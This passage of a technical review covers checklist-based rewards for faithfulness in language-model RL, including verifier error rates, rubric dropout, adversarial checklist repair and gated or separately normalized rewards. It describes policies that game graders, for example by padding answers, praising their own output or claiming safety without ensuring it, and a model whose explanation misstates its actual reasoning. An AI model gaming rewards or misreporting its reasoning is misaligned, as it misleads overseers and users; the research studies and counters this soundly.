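Suppose an answer makes ten claims with an average truthfulness score of 0.80. Of 11 checklist items, it states six correctly, contradicts one and omits four. Its recall is 6/11 ≈ 0.55 and its precision is 6/7 ≈ 0.86, so the three main terms add up to about 0.75. Adding an invented claim with a truthfulness score of 0.10 lowers the total by about 0.03. Correctly stating one more checklist item roughly offsets this loss by raising the recall and precision terms.

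Li and colleagues tested each part of the reward separately. In the table, precision is the share of claims rated as supported in the evaluation. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 64 for LongFact and 32 for LongWiki, capped at 100%.

| Reward | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.4% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 43.5% |
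| Checklist only | 72.9% | 67.2% | 67.8% | 42.4% |
| Truthfulness only | 63.3% | 79.3% | 36.9% | 72.4% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 68.1% | 55.2% |

With the checklist alone, the model stated more facts, but the share of its claims that were supported fell slightly, even though every item on the list was a verified fact. The truthfulness reward alone made answers much more accurate, but it nearly halved recall on LongWiki. Only combining the two rewards improved all four figures. The combination raised FActScore, which measures the share of supported facts in biographies, from 46.8% to 61.2%.

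These gains may be overstated because the same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, verified the claims for both training and the benchmarks. Any false claim it tends to accept could raise both the reward and the test score. GPT-4.1 compared answers independently and preferred those of the fully trained model on LongFact 94.6% of the time. It also preferred those of the checklist-only model 95.0% of the time, even though that model's claims had become slightly less reliable. The preference therefore reflects coverage more than accuracy.

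The truthfulness model classified only 83.5% of claims correctly on a test with equal numbers of true and false ones. The checklist can include only facts that the base model already states at least occasionally. But computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward that searched for evidence each time.

### When the source is a document

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *From Refuse to Richness*. Half of the 4,000 training prompts included documents. For each prompt, two models each wrote a list of key points, and a third merged the lists, keeping every distinct point up to a limit of 25. Required points add up to 0.8 to the score, and optional points count only if the answer covers every required one. An answer with three of four required points and every optional point therefore scores 0.6.

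Qwen3-4B was trained with this coverage score, with a support score that is 1 only if the judge finds no unsupported sentence, or with both. The combined reward was 50% support, 40% coverage, and 10% whether a judge preferred the answer to one from the untrained model. The results below are for FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that supplies a source document, with a Gemini model as the judge.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
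|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.7% | 64.5% | 9.7 |
| Coverage only | 27.1% | 87.8% | 28.5 |
| Support only | 85.5% | 45.6% | 4.6 |
| Combined | 60.8% | 78.7% | 15.5 |

Rewarding coverage alone made fully supported answers much rarer, but longer answers also have more chances to include an unsupported sentence. If sentences failed independently and every answer had the average length, the share of supported sentences would have risen from about 92% to about 96%, so individual sentences may have been no less faithful than before. A reader who relies on the whole answer is still more likely to encounter an unsupported claim. Rewarding support alone has the opposite problem, because a model can earn that reward by saying very little.

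### What the criteria can express

A checklist can cover several parts of faithfulness to a source by requiring particular facts and forbidding particular claims, but its writer has to foresee which claims to forbid. For the article about Zac Goldsmith, the checklist writer would have had to guess that a model would add the year of the election.

General criteria can cover claims that nobody foresaw. One list in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes checks that a response doesn't combine separate facts from the source into a claim the source doesn't make, and that any statement that the source can't answer the question is true. For borderline cases, the list allows paraphrases and sensible conclusions that the source clearly points to. This makes the standard much more explicit than simply asking a judge whether the response is faithful.

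To apply such criteria, the verifier needs the source and must examine every claim. *V-Rubrics*, which deals with questions about images, gives its verifier the response and one criterion at a time, but not the image. The verifier can therefore check only the image details that the criterion describes, and an invented detail that no criterion covers will pass. The methods that improved precision most clearly all scored individual sentences or claims in addition to the checklist. Even then, the result depends on the verifier reading the criteria correctly and the checklist omitting nothing important.

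Reasoning faithfulness is much harder to assess with a checklist. Criteria can assess whether the written steps are relevant and valid. For example, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes checklists by Yuan and colleagues that penalize spurious steps in maths solutions, which a check of the final answer would miss. Penalizing such steps can improve the written argument, but it doesn't show whether the model used that argument to reach its answer.

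Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. That explanation would score very well on an ordinary checklist because it describes the method a maths teacher would expect. An accurate account of the two internal pathways Claude used would probably fail the same criteria and receive a lower reward. KLCF avoids this problem only because its factual rewards depend on the final answer and not on the reasoning.

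A designer could add a criterion such as "The explanation mentions the professor's hint if the hint changed the answer." The verifier can check whether the explanation mentions the hint, but it would need the result of a causal test to determine whether the hint changed the answer.

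## How models learn to exploit checklists

A policy can raise its checklist score in two ways without giving better answers. It can write text that the verifier wrongly accepts as meeting a criterion, or it can actually meet the criteria while getting worse in ways that no criterion covers. A more accurate verifier wrongly accepts less text, but it can't penalize a fault the checklist doesn't mention.

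Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate these failures. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own checklist. The reward came from either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same outputs against the same checklists but did not affect training. Any gap between the verifier's and the panel's scores must come from how they applied the criteria. The panel also compared outputs without seeing the checklists, to find out what they left out.

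On outputs from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both domains. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B agreed on 90 to 91%, which suggests that a smaller verifier can still be strong, though the researchers did not train a policy with it.

### Credit that the verifier should have withheld

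Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and asked what share of this new credit was wrong. For each criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, let $N_k$ be 1 if the verifier credits it now but did not 25 steps earlier, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel judges reject it. Then

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

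If the verifier newly credits four criteria worth 5, 3, 1 and 1 points, and the panel rejects the 3-point criterion and one of the 1-point criteria, the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%.

| Verifier used in training | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

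By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel judges unanimously rejected about two thirds of the credit the policy was newly earning. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria. Part of that difference is expected, because a criterion whose verdict has just changed is more likely to be borderline.

The rate can also rise without the verifier getting any worse, because it is a share of new credit and goes up when real improvements run out. That seems to be part of what happened here, since the panel's score on medical prompts rose from about 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

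The panel makes mistakes too. On a separate set of medical answers graded by human experts, its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 for agreement with the experts (macro-F1). The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3. The panel is therefore a reasonable check on the weak verifier, but when it disagrees with the strong one, it is less clear which is right, and some of the 15% to 28% may be the panel's errors.

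HealthBench is an outside check with its own prompts, criteria and grader (GPT-4.1). The policy trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. A developer who watched only GPT-4o-mini's score would have had no reason to stop training at step 200.

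### Three kinds of verifier error

The researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and had language models describe and sort the errors. Almost all fell into three groups of similar size. The invented examples below use the earlier article about the closed bridge, which doesn't say what caused the damage.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Summary that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
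| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | States that the bridge has closed and that buses will take a detour | "The bridge has closed." |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | States that the article gives no cause for the damage | A summary that never mentions the cause |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | States that buses will take a detour | "Buses across the bridge have been cancelled." |

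The loose match does the most harm to source faithfulness, because it rewards the policy for a claim that contradicts the article. Treating unstated information as stated would matter more for reasoning faithfulness. If a criterion requires an explanation to acknowledge that a hint changed the answer, a verifier that makes this error might accept an explanation that only mentions the hint.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. In the largest subgroup, at 32.9%, the criterion had two conditions and the response met only one. The grading instructions explicitly told the verifier to reject such responses, so a clearer instruction is unlikely to fix this. Splitting compound criteria before training is more promising because it removes the opportunity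 for this error.

Policies can also address the verifier directly. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models learned to praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant". This praise often led the grader to judge the advice relevant. Shan and Shao group this with other cases of surface matching, such as stating in a response that safety has been ensured without doing anything to ensure it.

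### What the checklist leaves out

The policy trained with the strong verifier still got worse in ways its reward didn't register. On 500 medical prompts, the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% when it judged with the checklist. Without the checklist, the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality, judged without the checklist | Original model | Trained model |
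|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In both domains, overall quality fell much less with the strong verifier than with the weak one. But even in the best case, science with the strong verifier, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons without the checklist.

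Two details of the judging make the result less stark. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Judges with other instructions might have scored the trained model higher. Factual correctness was also scored by the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two wrong claims and a 3 for three or four, so an answer that doubles in length will tend to lose marks even if the same proportion of its claims is true.

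Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what the criteria reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

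To connect these trends, the researchers compared responses to the same prompt at different stages of training. Pooling all prompts would have been misleading, because hard prompts produce both lower checklist scores and more errors. For a given prompt, responses that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were incorrect showed no relationship with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The trained model's extra errors thus seem to come from making more claims rather than from getting a larger share of them wrong.

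This evidence is correlational. Any two quantities that rise during training will tend to correlate, whether or not one causes the other, and nobody trained a second policy on the same prompts with more weight on avoiding errors. The HealthBench results don't establish causation either. Avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight there, and the trained model's quality fell less, but this was the same policy tested on other prompts, not a policy trained on the more balanced checklists.

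A checklist can reward a model more for adding claims than for avoiding false ones, which is the opposite of what source faithfulness requires. Suppose a checklist has ten equally weighted criteria, nine that require particular facts and one that requires no false statements. An answer with five of the facts and no errors scores 0.6. If the policy adds four more claims, two of which match criteria and one of which is false, the score rises to 0.7. After that, further false claims do not lower the score. A checklist of influences that an explanation should mention would create a similar incentive to list as many as possible.

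### Changing which criteria count

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses verifier error, on the premise that a fixed checklist gives the policy a stable target. If opening every answer with a bulleted summary satisfies a criterion such as "well-organized", the policy earns that credit at every step and on every prompt with a similar criterion.

Their remedy is to ignore a new random selection of each checklist's criteria at every training step. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same reduced list, so GRPO can still compare them. This takes one line of code and no extra calls to the verifier.

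Dropout doesn't change which rollouts come out ahead on average. Suppose that one rollout is two points above its group's average because it meets a single criterion worth 4 points that half the group meets. Another rollout, for a different prompt, has the same lead because it meets four such criteria worth 1 point each. Dropping each criterion with a probability of ½ halves both leads to an average of one point. But the standard deviation of the lead is 1 point for the first rollout and only 0.5 for the second. In general, if $\delta_k$ is the rollout's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average, and $f$ is the probability of dropping a criterion, the variance of the lead is

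$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

With dropout, an advantage that depends on one criterion gives a noisier signal than one spread over many, which should slow the learning of single-criterion tricks. The researchers offer this as intuition rather than an established mechanism. If it is correct, dropout delays these tricks, but they still increase reward.

Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded their outputs on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, its medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600. Overclaimed criteria are those that GPT-4o-mini accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

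| Criteria dropped | Medical score | Medical, overclaimed | Science score | Science, overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout had little effect on the best score each medical run reached, but scores declined less afterwards, and this benefit persisted over two full passes through the data. Late in training on science prompts, every response from the model without dropout ran to the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too few remained to represent a good answer. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the rollouts also did worse than the ordinary reward.

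Random dropping works less well when several criteria repeat one requirement. One checklist, about the age at which children get an elbow injury, has a criterion for stating that the peak is between 2 and 3 years and another for giving this interval in a separate sentence. It also requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and a section titled "Upper Age Limit", so a model can earn points for wording alone. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, which raises that chance to 50%. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons across model sizes and domains.

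The medical gains are less certain than the science gains. The researchers repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts. With half the criteria dropped, one run scored 26.2% and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the single run without dropout. In the first pair of runs, ordinary dropout also beat Block Dropout, the opposite of the reported order. The three-point difference between identical runs is larger than most of the medical gains, though smaller than the science gains of 6 to 7 points at 8 billion parameters.

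Exploitation remained high even where dropout worked best, with the verifier still overclaiming 29.5% of criteria. Dropout also can't correct omissions from a checklist, because it only removes criteria. It may even be a poor fit for faithfulness, because when it removes the only criterion against false statements, they carry no penalty on that training step. Yang and colleagues mention protecting essential criteria from dropout as a possible extension, but did not test it.

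### Attacking the checklist before training

A checklist for "What is the capital of France?" might ask only whether the response names Paris. A response that names Paris and places it in Asia would then earn full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use this example to introduce RubricArmor, a method that looks for such gaps before training begins. It works in rounds:

1. An attacker model writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect.
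2. The verifier confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the checklist to catch the defect.
4. The revision stands only if the defective response now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. It addresses omissions and vague criteria, which tend to lead to loose matching.

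The main test measured how often the checklists gave the better of two responses a higher score. RubricArmor's checklists did so an average of 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for checklists that a model wrote in one attempt. This accuracy depended on the attacker writing responses with deliberate defects. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and to 72.8% when it wrote full-scoring responses without deliberate defects. The improved checklists were only slightly longer than the originals, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one benchmark.

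The researchers then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor's checklists gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a competing method slightly outscored it on AlpacaEval (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor scored higher after correction for length (33.6% against 31.9%), which suggests that less of its gain came from padding. The researchers call this indirect evidence against reward hacking. "Indirect" seems right, because they did not track the gap between the training reward and an independent judge's scores, or count false claims.

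Each repair also covers only what the attacker found. A criterion that checks whether a response places Paris in Europe won't catch a wrong population figure. A policy in training produces far more responses than an attacker can write in seven rounds. The method also relies on a model to confirm defects, and if that model is wrong, it can add a criterion that penalizes good answers.

### Updating the checklist during training

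Another approach is to add criteria as gaps in the checklist show up in the policy's responses. Rezaei and colleagues compare responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier version and have a second model turn the differences into new criteria. In one of their examples, a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses earn the 9 points, but one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Only a comparison of the two suggests criteria that would score them differently.

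Their mathematical argument treats the true reward as a checklist of which the designer has written only part. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the update that the complete list would produce, $g_{\text{written}}$ the update from the written part, and $w_{\text{missing}}$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\|g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{written}}\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log \pi\|^2}\;\|w_{\text{missing}}\|_1$$

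where $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction in which training would change the weights to make a given output more likely. If the missing criteria carry 6 points and an update adds criteria worth 4 of them, the bound falls by two thirds. This is only an upper limit on the error, and it assumes that the new criteria belong on the true list, have the right weights and get correct verdicts.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method improved results by up to 8% over fixed checklists, on held-out checklists written by people and on public benchmarks. These tests measure answer quality and don't show how much exploitation remained. The method is also limited as a reward for faithfulness. It will probably miss a false claim that both responses share, because its instructions require every new criterion to reflect something in one of the two responses and to mark a difference between them.

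*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by giving the model that writes the criteria access to evidence. The policy is an agent that searches for sources and writes long reports with citations. GPT-4.1 writes the first criteria from search results. At each training step, it reads the agent's new reports and the documents the agent found, and adds criteria that reward useful discoveries and penalize faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which makes citations look very precise.

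To keep the list short, the training code retains the added criteria on which the rollouts' scores differ most and removes those on which all rollouts score the same. This saves computation, since identical scores on a criterion have no effect under GRPO. But once every rollout avoids a fault, the code removes the criterion against it, and the fault can return until GPT-4.1 detects it again.

Reinforcement learning raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter DR Tulu on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The largest gain, from 72.3 to 88.3, came on a benchmark that also grades whether citations support the claims. Training also rewarded citations, searching and formatting separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the checklist.

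Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *EvoRS*. They trained Qwen3-4B on writing and roleplay with several kinds of reward, then counted predefined signs of reward hacking in the outputs without knowing which method had produced them.

| Reward | Hacking in writing | Hacking in roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Fixed checklist for each prompt | 14.7% | 8.5% |
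| Checklist updated with DR Tulu's method | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| EvoRS | 6.5% | 5.3% |

In writing tasks, updating the criteria led to less hacking than using a fixed list, but still more than before training. In roleplay, updating did slightly worse than the fixed list. The developers of a rival method ran this comparison, and neither task resembles the research reports that DR Tulu's method was designed for.

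EvoRS also revises how the code turns verdicts into a reward. Every five steps, a model reviews recent outputs, proposes changes and tests them on those same outputs, keeping the current reward if no change helps. When Li and colleagues allowed changes only to the criteria, the roleplay score fell from 65.7 to 61.2, barely above the untrained model's 60.9. To explain the difference, they give the example of a response that contains unsupported statistics. If the response does well on everything else, a new criterion about evidence may hardly lower its score, but a separate penalty can lower it more.

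Revising the reward during training is also risky. Shan and Shao warn that if a checklist and a policy adapt to each other, the criteria can drift from their original purpose. *MetaRubric* (2026) tries to prevent this by revising criteria in response to the policy's errors while preserving what the initial checklist was meant to require.

### Paying for what an answer avoids

The evidence so far is discouraging on whether adding criteria for what a response should avoid can correct a checklist that rewards too much inclusion. Gunjal and colleagues saw no change in their HealthBench score when they removed such criteria, and Ryu and colleagues gained no precision by giving faults more weight. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, the share of prohibitions that the policy complied with fell from 59.4% to 53.0%, although each one was part of the reward.

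Models can exploit checklists partly because the checklist's writer has to guess which faults will occur. Mahmoud and colleagues describe work by He and colleagues, who saw models write long evaluations of their own answers to fool the verifier and added criteria against this. A criterion based on observed behavior targets a real fault, but it can be added only after someone has noticed that fault.

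The other reason is that meeting easier criteria can make up for failing a critical one in a weighted sum, a weakness that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also identifies. Besides a veto, one safeguard is to group criteria and give credit only if all of them are met. For the bridge article, the repair time and the absence of an invented cause could form one item. A summary that correctly gave six weeks but invented a cause would then earn nothing for that item. Grouping increases the penalty for the fault, but it also makes the verifier's most common error more likely, because the group is a compound requirement. The code should therefore get a separate verdict on each criterion and then combine them.

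## Combining the auxiliary signal with the task reward

Training usually uses a faithfulness score alongside the task reward. Because GRPO gives each rollout a single advantage, the training code has to merge the two signals, and the rule it uses can determine whether a wrong answer is reinforced.

Suppose we sample four rollouts from a policy for one question. Each has a correctness score $c$ of 1 or 0 and a proxy score $p$ between 0 and 1 that is meant to track faithfulness. The table compares adding the scores, $c + 2p$, with multiplying them, $c(1 + 2p)$.

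| Rollout | Correctness | Proxy | Sum | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.16 | 1.4 | +0.30 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | +1.34 | 2.8 | +1.51 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.27 | 0 | −0.90 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.45 | 0 | −0.90 |

### Adding the scores

Summing the two rewards makes the update reinforce the wrong answer, C, and discourage the right one, A. The obvious remedy is to reduce the proxy's weight. C outscores A only if the weight exceeds $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$, and no wrong answer can outscore a right one if the weight is below 1.

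That protection disappears when every answer in the group is wrong. If all four rollouts had a correctness of 0 and the same proxy scores as before, their advantages would be −0.86, +1.00, +1.00 and −1.13. A proxy weight of 2 or 0.01 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. So on questions the policy can't yet answer, even a tiny weight trains it only to raise the proxy.

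### Gating and what it costs

The product equals $c + 2cp$, the task reward plus a bonus that only correct answers can earn. This is gating, and the dependence bonus that Mendi and Bent tested has the same form. In the example group, gating restores the right order. Both correct answers have positive advantages, and C gains nothing from its high proxy score.

Gating keeps the proxy from overriding correctness, but it doesn't make the proxy more accurate. A still gets a positive advantage despite its low score, and B gets the largest one even if it got its 0.9 by exploiting the proxy. The problem grows as the policy improves, because once every answer in a group is right, the proxy alone determines the advantages. The same is true of ACRE's small penalty for failing the shuffle.

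A group with no correct answer is also a problem, because all four rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight rollouts will contain no correct answer, compared with about 4% of groups of 64. Gating also discards information about whether the explanation of a wrong answer is faithful. Even if C gives an honest account of an error and D an invented one, both get −0.90.

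A gate also needs a task label, which maths problems have but summaries and open-ended medical answers usually don't. A majority vote or a checklist score could replace the label, but a majority vote would let through mistakes that most samples share, and a checklist score is itself a proxy.

### An ungated sum in a search agent

Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes a training run in which the policy, Qwen3-4B, answered questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The reward was an ungated sum of five terms. One measured the answer's overlap with the reference answer (F1), and another, called grounding, measured its overlap with the retrieved passages. The other three penalized the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed actions.

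At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, although the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was at about 88%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the length limit because he suspected that outputs were being cut off, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

The grounding score may have been accurate throughout. An answer can consist entirely of words from a retrieved passage and still be wrong, so the agent could score better on this proxy while getting worse at the task.

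Verma's solution was a gate that opens gradually:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\cdot\,(\text{the other four terms})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gate is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. This partial credit is useful because it leaves fewer groups with identical rewards. Verma prefers this gate to one that is either open or shut, partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that reason is weak because GRPO never differentiates the reward.

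Verma reports that gating stopped the hacking. In a later ablation, however, a run without the gate did worse but did not collapse, so the gate seems only to have improved learning there. The measurements are also rough. Early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, and the best version of the agent scored 30.8% and 23.1% in two later evaluations with 500 questions per dataset. Verma warns that a gate can't help when nearly every answer is wrong, and suggests starting with supervised training, partial credit or easier problems.

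The formula also gates the penalties, so an agent that gives a completely wrong answer receives no extra penalty for wasted searches. For agents that operate websites, Verma recommends leaving safety and validity checks outside the gate. By the same reasoning, a penalty for invented citations should apply whether or not the final answer is right.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Another remedy is to change how GRPO processes the rewards rather than the rewards themselves. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when several rewards are added together and the total is then normalized. With two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1, the totals could be 0 and 1, or 0 and 2. In both cases the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation), so a rollout that meets both goals gets the same advantage as one that meets only one.

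Summing can also make rollouts in the same group indistinguishable. If the worked group had a fifth rollout with a right answer and a proxy score of 0.4, its sum would be 1.8, the same as C's, so GRPO would give a right and a wrong answer the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves in general that summing first erases every difference between rollouts with equal totals.

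GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, reverses the order:

1. For each reward $k$, the code subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation.
2. It adds the normalized scores, using the designer's weights $w_k$:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

3. It normalizes these sums across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

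In the example with two rollouts, totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41, twice the values for 0 and 1. But GDPO doesn't recover every distinction. With equal weights, it gives zero advantages when one reward is (1, 1, 0) across three rollouts and the other is (0, 0, 1), because the two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites and cancel. This example is also from Liu and colleagues, but they write that the advantages would be nonzero.

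The worked group shows a more important limit. These are the advantages before the batch step, which changes their size but not their order:

| Rollout | Correctness, normalized | Proxy, normalized | Equal weights | Proxy weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | +1.00 | −0.86 | +0.14 | −0.73 |
| B (right) | +1.00 | +1.00 | +2.00 | +2.99 |
| C (wrong) | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 | +0.99 |
| D (wrong) | −1.00 | −1.13 | −2.13 | −3.26 |

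With a proxy weight of 2, separate normalization favors C over A even more strongly than the plain sum did. The proxy scores have a standard deviation of 0.38, compared with 0.50 for correctness, so dividing each reward by its standard deviation increases the proxy's relative influence. Equal weights under GDPO act like a proxy weight of about 1.33 in a plain sum. GDPO puts the rewards on a common scale but doesn't give correctness priority. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of caregiver agents, similarly objects that a rollout that violates a safety rule can still get a positive advantage under GDPO if its other rewards are high enough.

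A common scale helps when one reward varies much more than the others. *Decomposer* (2026) notes that such a reward can dominate a plain sum whatever weights the designer chose. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Dropping the standard deviation from GRPO, as some other methods do, left the model with no correctly formatted outputs.

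Liu and colleagues' maths experiments combined a reward for correctness with one for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Under both methods, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the constraint. They then gated the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME, a school maths competition.

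| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Both ungated versions made the model less accurate than before training. Gating alone recovered about as much accuracy as GDPO alone, but produced more long answers. Only the combination of gating and GDPO was more accurate than the untrained model.

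### Whether the two reports conflict

Verma also tried normalizing each reward separately within its group before combining the rewards, and reports that this failed in all four versions. The book calls the method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization (GDPO) and distinguishes it from NVIDIA's method with the same acronym, though both share this central step.

Liu and colleagues found that gating worked better than adjusting weights, and Verma reached the same conclusion. They disagree about whether separate normalization adds anything once there is a gate.

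Part of the answer may be whether gating comes before normalization. Verma's first version normalized all five rewards as separate channels, and only the third is described as gated. If the code normalizes the ungated proxy, wrong answers can benefit from it again, as C does in the table above. If the code instead multiplies each proxy score by correctness before normalizing, the scores become 0.2, 0.9, 0 and 0. With a proxy weight of 2, the four advantages are then +0.59, +4.38, −2.49 and −2.49, which puts both right answers above both wrong ones. Liu and colleagues also gated their length reward before normalizing it.

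The number of rewards also matters. Verma argues that giving every reward channel the same variance dilutes the correctness signal, and the coding experiments by Liu and colleagues offer some support. When they added a third, ungated reward for code that runs without errors, GDPO's pass rate fell by between 0.2 and 3.3 points on all four benchmarks, while GRPO's rose on three of them. With three rewards, the two methods had about the same pass rate, although GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its responses were too long less often.

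Verma's other explanation is that the rewards in a search agent are correlated. A thorough search tends to improve both the answer and its grounding but also uses more resources, so the signals can partly cancel. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts for correlations between rewards, but applying it to GDPO's final step multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number. This changes the size of the update but not which rollouts it favors, so it would not undo the cancellation.

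The evidence for the negative result is also limited. One of Verma's four versions crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory at around step 213, and the book gives no accuracy figures for the first two. The gated baseline also used a separate technique to keep the policy's outputs varied. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses NVIDIA's GDPO to train a search agent, so other researchers have not ruled out the method in this setting. Separate normalization probably helps with a few rewards on very different scales, provided that correctness gates the easy ones. Verma's runs don't establish whether it helps in the harder case of five overlapping rewards.

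### Changing the weights during training

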